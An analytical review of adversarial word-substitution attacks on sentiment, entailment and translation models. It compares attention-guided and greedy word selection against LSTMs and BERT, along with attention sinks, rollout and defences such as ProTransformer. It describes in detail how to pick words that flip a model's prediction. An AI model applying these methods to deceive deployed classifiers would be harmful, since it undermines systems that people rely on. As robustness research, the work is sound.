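*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a similar contrast among transformers. It uses an artificial task in which each class has its own vocabulary, so any single token identifies the class. A transformer with one layer and one head nevertheless learns to concentrate its attention on a few tokens, and changing one token easily reverses its prediction. The effect gradually disappears as the model gets more heads and layers, because different heads concentrate on different tokens. Real reviews are much messier, but the result suggests that the LSTM's weakness to ASMAX may come from having only one set of attention weights rather than from being recurrent. The experiment by Hsieh and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, since their LSTM has both properties.

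They also compared the two architectures on translation, using 200 sentence pairs. With up to three word changes, GS-EC made a chosen keyword appear in 27.5% of the LSTM's translations and 10.5% of a transformer's. This supports their broader claim that transformers are more robust. But they didn't test attention-based attacks on translation, so these results don't help determine whether high-attention or low-attention words are better targets.

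### The missing control

ASMAX-GR changed BERT's label on 17% of Yelp reviews and ASMIN-GR on 11%, compared with 0.8% for RANDOM. This comparison can't isolate the effect of attention, because RANDOM differs from the attention attacks in two ways. It picks the position at random, and it makes only one replacement per trial, while the attention attacks keep trying replacements in the same position.

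RANDOM's 0.8% is roughly the share of all possible one-word changes that flip the label. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that is an average of 240 successful replacements per position. An attack that keeps trying replacements at a random position needs only one to work, so its success rate is the share of positions that have at least one successful replacement. That share could be anywhere from about 0.8%, if all the successes came from a few positions where any replacement works, to 100%, if every position had 240 successful replacements.

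The experiment lacks a control attack that picks a random position and then searches for a replacement as hard as ASMAX does. If this control succeeded on 14% of the Yelp reviews, ASMAX's 17% would be a gain of 3 percentage points, and ASMIN would be slightly worse than picking a word at random. If it succeeded on 5%, both the most-attended and the least-attended words would be better targets than an average word.

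ASMIN is only a partial substitute for this control. It searches as extensively as ASMAX, and the two perform equally well against BERT on MultiNLI. This result would be expected if attention scores held no information about which words are vulnerable, but also if the most-attended and least-attended words were both vulnerable and the words in between were not.

Later work found that a random attack can be effective if it can change several words and keeps trying. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked a BERT model that classifies movie reviews. Their simplest baseline goes through the words once in random order and tries one random replacement for each, drawn from words with similar embeddings. It keeps a replacement only if that brings the model closer to an error. They then let the attack keep sampling until the label changed, up to a maximum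 number of tries, without improving how it chose word positions. This raised the success rate from 68% to 99% with no further limits on the replacements, and from 11.5% to 17.3% under strict similarity limits. The latter is about the same as the 17.0% for an attack that ranks words by the effect of deleting them.

Yoo and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the comparison, in which only the order of the words changes and the replacement search stays the same. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, their results depended heavily on where the replacements came from:

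| Source of replacements | Random order | Ranked by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Words with similar embeddings | 29.9% | 33.7% |
| WordNet, a database of synonyms | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| HowNet, a database of word meanings | 72.3% | 91.9% |

These figures probably understate how much word selection matters when an attacker can change only one word. A multi-word attack can make up for a poor first choice by changing more words. In the tests by Berger and colleagues without similarity limits, attacks in random order changed 20% of the words, compared with 16% for attacks that ranked words by deletion. A one-word attack can't compensate this way, so a random choice should fall further behind greedy selection. It is unknown whether it would fall behind ASMAX, or by how much.

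### Whether the altered texts keep their labels

These success rates count every changed prediction, even when the replacement also changed the true label. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) requires fluency and similar meaning in its definition of a one-word attack, but the GR attacks have neither requirement and can insert any word in the vocabulary. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that GS-GR sometimes turns "good restaurant" into "bad restaurant", and they designed the embedding constraint to avoid such cases.

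The constraint helps only a little. Where GS-GR produced "absolutely great 0 !", GS-EC produced "absolutely great soluble !". Hsieh and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge each altered review, and counted how often their answers matched the true label:

| Attack | Model | Answers matching the true label |
|---|---|---|
| GS-GR | BERT | 64.6% |
| GS-EC | BERT | 68.8% |
| GS-EC | LSTM | 52.1% |

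Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so the workers could barely tell which label the altered LSTM reviews were supposed to have. Hsieh and colleagues give no matching figure for the original reviews, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks and how much from careless rating or reviews that were hard to rate.

These ratings weaken the case that BERT is more robust. Multiplying each success rate by the share of matching answers lowers GS-EC's rate from 78% to about 41% against the LSTM, and from 50% to about 34% against BERT. The gap between the models shrinks from 28 points to about 6. This correction is rough, because a lucky guess counts as a match, but it shows that the gap depends heavily on which altered texts are valid.

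Nobody rated the output of the attention attacks. Greedy selection may well change the true label more often than those attacks do, because the word whose removal changes the model's output most is often the word that expresses the sentiment. The raw rates could therefore exaggerate greedy selection's lead. But the same correction lowers GS-GR's rate against BERT from 52% to about 34%, which is still twice ASMAX-GR's uncorrected 17%.

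MultiNLI had no human ratings, for budget reasons. Of the three printed GS-EC examples, only the change from "great interest" to "vast interest" clearly preserves the correct answer. In another, the first sentence is "No, I don't know" and the second is "Yes, I know", a contradiction. GS-EC changes the second sentence to "Yes, I renovated", and BERT's answer becomes "neutral". Most people would probably give the same answer. In the third, GS-EC removes the word "retaliation" from the first sentence, while the second still mentions retaliation claims. BERT no longer predicts entailment, which is also reasonable.

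Entailment depends on the exact relation between two sentences, so swapping in a random word can easily change the right answer. This may partly explain why every attack did better on MultiNLI than on Yelp. Even RANDOM, with one random replacement, changed BERT's answer 9.2% of the time.

### The dispute over meaning-changing substitutions

Attacks that use only supposed synonyms face a similar objection. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label that humans give it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) dispute the claim about meaning in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They tested TextFooler and three other word-replacement attacks on BERT, using news articles and Yelp reviews. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 replacements, each highlighted in a short excerpt, and asked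 whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements reached an average rating of "somewhat agree", compared with 7% for BERT-ATTACK.

From these ratings Hauser and colleagues estimate how many complete attacks are valid. They count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, and $v$ is the share of replacements that preserve the meaning, then

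$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, although they are not. The researchers argue that the estimate therefore overstates how many attacks preserve meaning, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes than a sentence with one.

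The 96–99% figure does not apply to one-word attacks, because much of it comes from raising $v$ to the number of words changed. With $v = 0.24$, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. But the attacks by Hsieh and colleagues choose replacements from the whole vocabulary rather than from near-synonyms, so their $v$ may be well below 0.24.

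The two sets of human ratings also measure different things, since Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning and Hsieh and colleagues asked about the label. A reader can tell that "Absolutely great soluble" is a positive review even though it does not mean the same as "absolutely great", so the 24% and the 68.8% are compatible. The wording of the question matters too. Hauser and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found more agreement because raters who see two long, nearly identical texts call them similar without checking the changed words.

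Attack success rates fall sharply when the altered text must stay closer to the original. TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version, which lets the text drift from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original, its success rate on Yelp fell from 90% to 49%. Tighter similarity thresholds brought it down to 11%. ASMAX and ASMIN have had no comparable test, so it is unknown whether either would still succeed at all against BERT under such rules.

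Unfamiliar words could also account for some of the successes. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler inserts into Yelp reviews occur a median of 19 times in the training data, compared with 4,240 for the words it replaces. Adding random substitutions of similar words to BERT's training cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90% to 30%. A word drawn at random from the whole vocabulary will often be just as unusual in a restaurant review. An attack that inserts "soluble" may succeed because the word is rare in the reviews used for training, regardless of where it is inserted.

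### Replications

No independent study appears to have repeated the comparison of the most-attended and least-attended words. The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of the robustness of recurrent and self-attentive neural networks* (Hsieh, 2020), covers attention-based selection and the other attack methods, but it belongs to the same line of work.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a more recent study of models that detect phishing in text messages, targets high-attention tokens but not low-attention ones. Its attack ranks tokens by their attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads, and alters the top 3, 6 or 10. The study used attention because untargeted attacks had barely affected its two transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Since the attack changes at least three tokens at a time, it can't show whether the single most-attended word is vulnerable.

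## Why first-layer and last-layer attention pick out different things

Hsieh and colleagues report only one result for last-layer attention, in a footnote. With last-layer scores, ASMAX-EC succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 17% with first-layer scores against BERT on the Yelp reviews. They call their comparison of the two layers a pilot study. They don't report a result for the word with the lowest last-layer attention or say which model they tested, although it was presumably the full BERT.

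The gap could still be chance. Suppose the last-layer attack changed 9 of the same 100 labels. If the first-layer attack also changed all 9, then it alone succeeded on 8 reviews and the last-layer attack alone succeeded on none. Equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different reviews, the split is 17–9, and equally good attacks would produce one at least that lopsided about 17% of the time. In any case, the most-attended word in the last layer was no better a target than the least-attended word in the first, for which ASMIN-EC succeeded 10% of the time.

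A difference between the layers would not be surprising, because last-layer attention weights don't apply directly to the words an attacker can replace.

### What each position holds

In the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the word there, its position number and which sentence it belongs to, so a high weight on that position is a high weight on that word. First-layer attention therefore takes little account of context. For example, if "really good food" and "hardly good food" appear at the same place in a review, the ratio between the weights that [CLS] gives to "good" and "food" in any one head is the same for both phrases, because the logits for those two words do not depend on the word before them. First-layer scores can reflect that "good" is the kind of word that attracts attention, but not that "hardly" has reversed its meaning. This may be one reason why first-layer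 ASMAX did so much worse than greedy selection, which runs the whole model.

By the last layer, the vector at each position combines information from different words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. For each position and layer, they computed the gradient of the vector with respect to every input token. A token's share of the vector is the size of its gradient divided by the total for all input tokens.

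| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The attention step in layer 12 takes as input the vectors that layer 11 produces, and at 30% of positions another token contributes more to the vector than the position's own token does. Replacing the word with the highest last-layer weight may therefore change only a small part of what [CLS] receives from that position.

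The original word can usually still be recovered from its last-layer vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each vector back into its input embedding, and the closest token in the same text was the right one 93% of the time even after the last layer. The own-token share of 10.7% is about six times what an equal split over 58 tokens would give. Most of the rest comes from close neighbours, so a high last-layer weight may well point to the right phrase but the wrong word in it, which is little help to an attacker who can change only one word.

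In the last layer, it also matters how the attacker computes the scores. Since the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, only the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention matrix can affect the label. In a 50-token text, a column average would take 49 of its 50 weights from rows that have no effect on the label. If Hsieh and colleagues used the column average, the poor last-layer result is weak evidence about the attention that reaches the classifier.

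The last layer is still important to the prediction. In later experiments that masked attention weights directly, the twelfth layer was the most sensitive. But masking a weight removes everything at that position, while replacing a word changes only what came from that word.

### Where the attention goes

The layers also differ in which tokens receive the most attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* measured this in pre-trained BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Heads in the early layers often attend to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives more than half of all attention. It occurs twice in each passage, so it would receive about 1/64 if attention were split equally among tokens.

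Some first-layer heads spread their attention widely, typically giving no word more than 10%. Another first-layer head puts over half of its attention on the next token. Nearly every word is the next token for exactly one other, so this head adds about the same amount to every column average and doesn't help to rank the words. If [CLS] follows the same pattern, the head's [CLS] row would favour the first word of the text, whatever that word is.

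In the last layer, [CLS] attends broadly. The entropy of its attention, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, averages 3.89 nats, about the same as an equal split over 49 tokens. The highest-weighted word may therefore be only slightly ahead of many others. These measurements come from BERT before it was trained to classify reviews, and that training could concentrate the last layer's attention on fewer tokens.

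*What Does BERT Look At?* suggests that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. [SEP] probably does not gather information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because it gives over 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP]. From layer 5 on, the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to the attention weights on [SEP] is also very small, so slightly more or less attention to [SEP] hardly changes the output.

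Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little relevance. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, applies the term to the special tokens in BERT's deeper layers. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, reports that in the deeper layers of BERT-like models the sink is [SEP] or the punctuation at the end of the sentence, rather than [CLS].

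Training seems to influence which token becomes the sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) studies text-generating models, where the sink is usually the first token. If training always placed a special start token first, removing that token at test time removed the sink. This fits a suggestion in *What Does BERT Look At?* that BERT may treat [CLS] and [SEP] differently because they appear in every input and training never masks them.

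*Attention Sinks* (2025) offers a rival to the no-op explanation by constructing a two-layer model in which the sink is useful. All the tokens after a [SEP] attend to it and receive a shared mark from its value vector, and the second layer uses the mark to find those tokens and average them. This proves that a sink can carry information, but in a model that the researchers built by hand. In BERT, the small gradients and the size of the vectors that heads add for [SEP] both favour the no-op explanation.

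### High weights on short vectors

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the layer's output matrix. They did this for pre-trained BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages.

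They found that [SEP] tends to have a short vector when its weight is high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for periods and commas. The short vectors largely cancel the high weights, so these tokens contribute much less to the output than you would expect from their weights. For all other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

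Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. So a frequent word such as "the" can receive a high weight and still contribute little. If [CLS] gives "the" a weight of 0.20 and "awful" a weight of 0.10, but the vector for "awful" is three times as long, "awful" contributes 1.5 times as much. ASMAX would still replace "the". Multiplying weight by vector length would correct this, but Hsieh and colleagues used the weights alone.

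Brunner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the special tokens with a different method. If two tokens had identical value vectors, a head could move weight from one to the other without changing its output. More generally, once a text has more tokens than the 64 dimensions of a head's value vectors, some combinations of weight changes always cancel out. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention that doesn't affect the output and call the remainder "effective attention". Effective attention lacks the peaks that raw attention has at [SEP] in the middle layers and at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. For texts of up to 64 tokens, raw and effective attention are normally identical.

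Both corrections describe the original text, but an attacker changes that text. On the value path, the effect of a new word is proportional to the full raw weight, including any part that had no effect before. A comma with a weight of 0.30 and a vector near zero contributes almost nothing, but a noun in its place would contribute a lot if it kept the weight. The noun may not keep that weight, because the replacement also changes the key, and the comma probably attracted attention partly because it was a comma. Weight times vector length therefore estimates the damage from removing a word, but not from replacing it.

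### Tracing attention back to the words

Last-layer attention says how much [CLS] takes from each position but not which words the position holds. Attention rollout tries to fill this gap by following the weights back through every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A_l$, and then mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

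$$\tilde{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1} \cdots \tilde{A}_1$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ estimates how much each input token reaches the final [CLS] vector.

Suppose a two-layer model reads the three-word review "not very good". In layer 2, [CLS] gives weights of 0.20 to itself, 0.10 to "not", 0.60 to "very" and 0.10 to "good", so "very" is the top word by raw last-layer attention. Mixing in the identity matrix halves each weight and adds 0.50 at the token's own position. The table shows invented weights after this step, with the rollout in the bottom row.

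| Row | [CLS] | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, from "not" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, from "very" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, from "good" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, from [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| *Rollout, from [CLS]* | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0.20 | 0.255 |

The word "good" can influence the final [CLS] vector through any of the four positions. The product of the weights is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 through [CLS] itself, 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 through "very", 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 through "good", and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 through "not". The total is 0.255, which makes "good" the top word, although it tied for the lowest in the raw last-layer weights.

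To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared each token's attention from [CLS] with its gradient score, defined earlier, and its deletion score, which is the change in the correct answer's probability when an "unknown" marker replaces the token. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

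| Attention score | With deletion | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw, third layer | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Raw, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Raw first-layer attention agrees with deletion almost as well as rollout does, and far better than raw last-layer attention. The footnote by Hsieh and colleagues gives the same order. The task may suit the first layer because the answer depends mainly on one noun, whose form usually shows whether it is singular or plural.

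Special tokens also affect these correlations. Rollout over the first layer alone has a correlation with deletion of only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for the raw weights. But its [CLS] row differs from the raw row only in the extra 0.50 for [CLS] itself, which doesn't change the order of the words, so the drop must come from including [CLS] in the ranking. An attacker who can only replace words would do equally well with this rollout or the raw weights.

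Rollout's advantage almost disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that is closer to the models under attack, on 100 sentences from the movie-review dataset SST-2. The average correlation with gradients was 0.12 for raw first-layer attention, 0.09 for raw last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. Each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so these differences are close to noise. None of the three scores would be a good substitute for the gradient.

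Studies from 2026 are even less favourable to rollout, although they compare attention with human explanations rather than the model's behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, used news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. They measured how often a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one; random guessing would give 0.5. For BERT-base, last-layer attention from [CLS] scored 0.523 and rollout scored 0.497. Their printed rollout formula multiplies the layers in the opposite order from Abnar and Zuidema's, so 0.497 is not a fair test of rollout if their code does the same.

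In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) compared several methods by F1 score, which rewards finding the words people marked as important and penalises picking other words.

| Method | SST-2 (movie reviews) | CoLA (grammar) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |

Rollout did much worse than chance on movie reviews. Attention sinks may be the cause, since rollout counts attention weights in full even when the vectors they weight are short. If the middle layers give [SEP] half their attention and [SEP] mostly attends to itself, rollout will attribute a large share of the result to [SEP], although it contributes little. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and assumes that the residual connection and the attention output matter equally. *Interior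 interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the hidden vectors change.

Mihaila's other results suggest that averaging over heads hides some of the information in the last layer. He trained a small network to predict the marked words from the last layer's weights, keeping the 12 heads separate. Using only the weights from [CLS] to each token, it scored 0.397 on movie reviews, compared with 0.327 for the plain average. The network had an advantage because it learned from marked words in the other two datasets, but an attacker who averages the heads first could not use the differences between them.

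However, matching human explanations doesn't prove that a word is vulnerable. On hate speech, Mihaila's network did best (0.503) with the weights from each token to [CLS]. In the last layer, the classifier never uses the rows those weights belong to, so the weights may correlate with important words but can't have influenced the label.

### Which words an attacker would replace

Hsieh and colleagues don't say how they handled special tokens or punctuation, and no one appears to have tested how that choice affects an attack. The measurements on pre-trained BERT still suggest which words would rank highest and lowest.

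An ASMAX attacker has to exclude [CLS] and [SEP]. Excluding punctuation is optional, and the choice matters most in the last layer. If periods and commas count as words, a last-layer ASMAX attack would probably often replace one of them, which could explain a success rate under 10% without any mixing of words. If the attacker excludes punctuation too, the top word would often score only slightly higher than the others because [CLS] attends so broadly.

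Excluding a list of tokens may not remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds that other tokens can become sinks in the middle layers and stop being sinks some layers later. The paper does not show that BERT has such sinks, but if BERT does, a last-layer attack could pick an ordinary word that attracts attention for reasons unrelated to the label.

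The order of averaging the heads and dropping [SEP] can also change which word ranks first. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to [SEP], 0.08 to "good" and 0.02 to "food", while another gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Averaging the heads and then dropping [SEP] puts "food" first, with 0.26 against 0.24. Dropping [SEP] and rescaling each head to sum to 1 before averaging puts "good" first, with 0.62 against 0.38. If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, averaging first is better, because rescaling magnifies the weights of a head that is doing almost nothing.

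Special tokens would matter less for ASMIN because they usually rank high, though [CLS] may be an exception in the last layer, where attention has moved to [SEP] and punctuation. The larger difficulty is that many words have nearly the same low score, so tiny differences decide which one ranks last.

A low score also means different things in the two layers. In the first layer, little information from the word reaches other positions, although the residual connection keeps the word available to later layers. In the last layer, other positions may already contain the word's information, as happened with "good" in the rollout example. A last-layer ASMIN attack could therefore target an important word, and might do better than last-layer ASMAX. This is a guess, because the footnote by Hsieh and colleagues covers only ASMAX.

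Replacing a low-attention word can also change the output at that word's own position. For example, in the layer-8 head that links direct objects to their verbs, a non-noun mostly attends to [SEP] as a no-op, but a noun in its place could attend to a verb instead.

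## How attention and internal representations change under attack

To see how attention changes when an attacker replaces a word, Hsieh and colleagues compared attention scores before and after a successful GS-EC attack, which combines greedy selection with the embedding constraint. They report that attention shifts a lot in the LSTM but stays stable in BERT. The only evidence they print is one example sentence, "I truly enjoyed my visit here".

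### One sentence before and after the attack

Both models first labelled the sentence positive, and both attacks changed the label to negative. The attack on the LSTM replaced "my" with "cello", and the attack on BERT replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed".

| Word | LSTM before | LSTM after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| truly | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
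| enjoyed (BERT after: jammed) | 0.528 | 0.309 | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| my (LSTM after: cello) | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| visit | 0.090 | 0.267 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| here | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| *Remainder* | 0.043 | 0.118 | 0.286 | 0.274 |

The remainder is whatever brings each column to 1. It presumably belongs to punctuation and, in BERT, to the special tokens.

In the LSTM, the attention score of "enjoyed" falls by 0.219. Most of the lost attention goes to "visit", whose score triples. The score of "cello" is less than half that of "my", the word it replaced. This can happen because the LSTM runs over the sentence in both directions before the attention layer computes its weights. Replacing "my" therefore changes the LSTM's state at every other word, including the words before it, and the attention layer scores these changed states.

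In BERT, no listed score moves by more than 0.01, and "jammed" gets almost the same score as "enjoyed" did. The total shift makes the two models easier to compare:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |a'_j - a_j|$$

where $a_j$ and $a'_j$ are the scores at position $j$ before and after the attack. Over the six listed words, $D$ is about 0.28 for the LSTM and 0.01 for BERT. Treating the remainder as a seventh word raises these to 0.32 and 0.02. The LSTM's attention also becomes more even. The entropy of its six scores, rescaled to sum to 1, equals that of an equal split over 4.0 words before the attack and 4.7 words after it. For BERT the figures are 5.5 and 5.4.

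Hsieh and colleagues present BERT's stable attention map as an illustration of its robustness, but the attack still flipped BERT's prediction. A stable attention map therefore doesn't indicate that a prediction is safe. Monitoring for sudden shifts in attention would have caught the attack on the LSTM but missed the one on BERT.

In both models the attack replaced the word with the second-highest score, so ASMAX would have picked a different word each time.

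One sentence per model is very little evidence, and the examples aren't directly comparable because the attacks changed different words. "I truly enjoyed cello visit here" is still clearly positive, but "I truly jammed my visit here" has lost the only word that expressed an opinion, so BERT's new answer is easier to defend. The embedding constraint may also favour replacements that have little effect on the model, which could keep the attention map from changing much.

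### How the output can change without the weights

The earlier formula for replacing a whole word explains how a prediction can flip while attention stays put. If the weight $a$ on the replaced word does not change, the formula reduces to

$$z_i' - z_i = a\,(v_j' - v_j)$$

and all the damage comes through the value path. Suppose that ten words each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1 along some direction that the classifier associates with positive reviews. The output in that direction is 1. If the attacker replaces one word with another whose value is −19, the output becomes 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, although every weight is the same as before.

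Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, describe this weakness in statistical terms. The attention output is the vector $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

$$z = \arg\min_z \sum_j a_j\,\|v_j - z\|^2$$

An average minimizes squared distances, so a single extreme value can move $z$ a long way. Hou and colleagues report that attacks significantly increase the distance between $v_j$ and $z$ for the altered tokens, as you'd expect if attacks do some of their harm through the values.

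Their defence gives outlying values less influence. In one version it multiplies each attention weight by

$$w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a chosen cut-off, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the ten-word example with $\gamma = 4$, the nine original words are at distance 2 from the output of −1 and get a factor of 0.25. The new word is at distance 18 and gets a factor of zero, so the output returns to 1. Hou and colleagues report that their defence improves BERT's performance under TextFooler by 19.5% without any retraining. This doesn't prove that the harm came only through values, because correcting one layer's output also changes the attention weights in all the layers above it.

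BERT's attention may also change more than its map shows. When one word is replaced, the ratios between the other words' attention weights stay the same within each row of a first-layer head, except in the replaced word's own row. But in the printed scores "truly" rises while "I" falls, so the map must either combine heads or rows that changed differently or come from a deeper layer. Hsieh and colleagues don't say which layer it shows. If the map averages two heads, and one raises a word's weight from 0.05 to 0.35 while the other lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10, the average stays at 0.225 and the map shows no change.

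### How the change spreads through the layers

Hsieh and colleagues also plotted how far the vector at each position moves when the attacker changes one word. After BERT's first layer, the change is large at only a few positions, but it gradually spreads over the whole sentence in later layers. The LSTM's vectors show a denser pattern. The sparse change after BERT's first layer fits their Theorem 1, although the theorem is about logits rather than these vectors.

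A toy model shows why sparseness wouldn't last. Suppose 20 positions attend equally to one another, and each layer adds the average of all the vectors to every position. A change of size 1 at one position moves each of the others by 0.05 in the first layer, about 5% as much as the replaced word's own position. Every position has now changed, so the change in the average doubles in the second layer, after which the other positions have moved 13% as much as the replaced one. This ratio reaches 26% after three layers and over 99% after twelve. Real heads attend unevenly and real layers transform the vectors, but real models also have residual connections and mix positions repeatedly.

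To put a number on the overall change, Hsieh and colleagues computed the relative embedding change

$$R_e = \frac{\|z - z_{adv}\|}{\|z\|}$$

where $z$ and $z_{adv}$ are the embeddings of the original and altered text. Under GS-EC on the sentiment task, the average is 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT. If a vector keeps its length, these values correspond to turning it by about 49 and 33 degrees. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 1.41.

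Hsieh and colleagues take the gap as support for their claim that BERT is more robust. The support is fairly weak, because $R_e$ depends on how each model arranges its vectors. If an attack moves a vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), $R_e$ is 1.41. If another model adds a third coordinate that equals 2 for every text, the same move gives an $R_e$ of 0.63. A classifier that ignores the third coordinate would make the same mistake in both cases.

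### The translation results

The translation experiments give some independent evidence on robustness. In the keyword attack mentioned earlier, GS-EC had a success rate of 27.5% against the LSTM and 10.5% against the six-layer transformer. In one example, the keyword is "Art", German for "kind" or "way". Changing "And in this vein" to "And as this vein" makes the transformer's translation begin "Und als diese Art".

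The two models differ by 17 points, more than four times the standard error of about 3.8 that separate samples would give, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Another test replaced one random word per sentence with a common misspelling and measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
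| LSTM | 25.10 | 13.44 | 46% |
| Transformer | 34.90 | 26.02 | 25% |

However, the two models differ in more than architecture. Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves but downloaded a trained transformer, which translated much better even before the attacks. A better-trained LSTM might have been more robust to both attacks.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reached a different ranking in the same year. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) compares LSTMs and transformers on three language pairs, with up to three substitutions per sentence. One attack may replace a word only with a close neighbour in embedding space, while another swaps characters. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that covers the same experiments, gives the relative loss in chrF, a quality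 score based on matching character sequences. These are the ranges for the models that work with whole words:

| Attack | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words | 15.0–15.6% | 18.6–20.7% |
| Character swaps | 23.6–24.9% | 21.6–23.2% |

The transformers are more robust to character swaps but less robust when a word is replaced by one with a similar embedding. The second result fits poorly with the theory of Hsieh and colleagues, who claim that self-attention has an advantage specifically under small perturbations, because the similar-embedding replacements are the small perturbations here. Which architecture is more robust seems to depend on the kind of edit.

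### Putting the original attention back

Attention seems to change under attack, since restoring the original weights corrected most of the misclassifications in one study of BERT-large, a version with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) took altered texts that had fooled the model and ran them again with the attention weights from the original texts in every layer. With the model fine-tuned in the usual way, this restored the correct label for 87% of the texts from TextBugger, which alters characters or words. It did the same for 91% of those from TextFooler and 87% of those from PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms.

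This is the main evidence against generalising from the stable attention map reported by Hsieh and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, since Shen and colleagues used attacks that can change several words and restored 384 separate maps instead of examining an average. But an attack can evidently depend on changes in attention that one averaged map would not show.

It is hard to say how much the result proves, partly because the swap works only for texts whose tokens line up one to one with those of the original. This excludes any replacement that BERT splits into a different number of tokens than the original word. The samples may also have been small, since the reported percentages match 20 of 23, 29 of 32 and 48 of 55 texts, although larger samples could produce the same figures.

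Many altered texts also stop fooling the model after almost any change to it. As a baseline, the table uses other results from Shen and colleagues to show the share of altered texts that still fool the model after each change. The first three rows are for Amazon reviews.

| Change to the model | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model trained on the same data | 47% | 41% | 58% |
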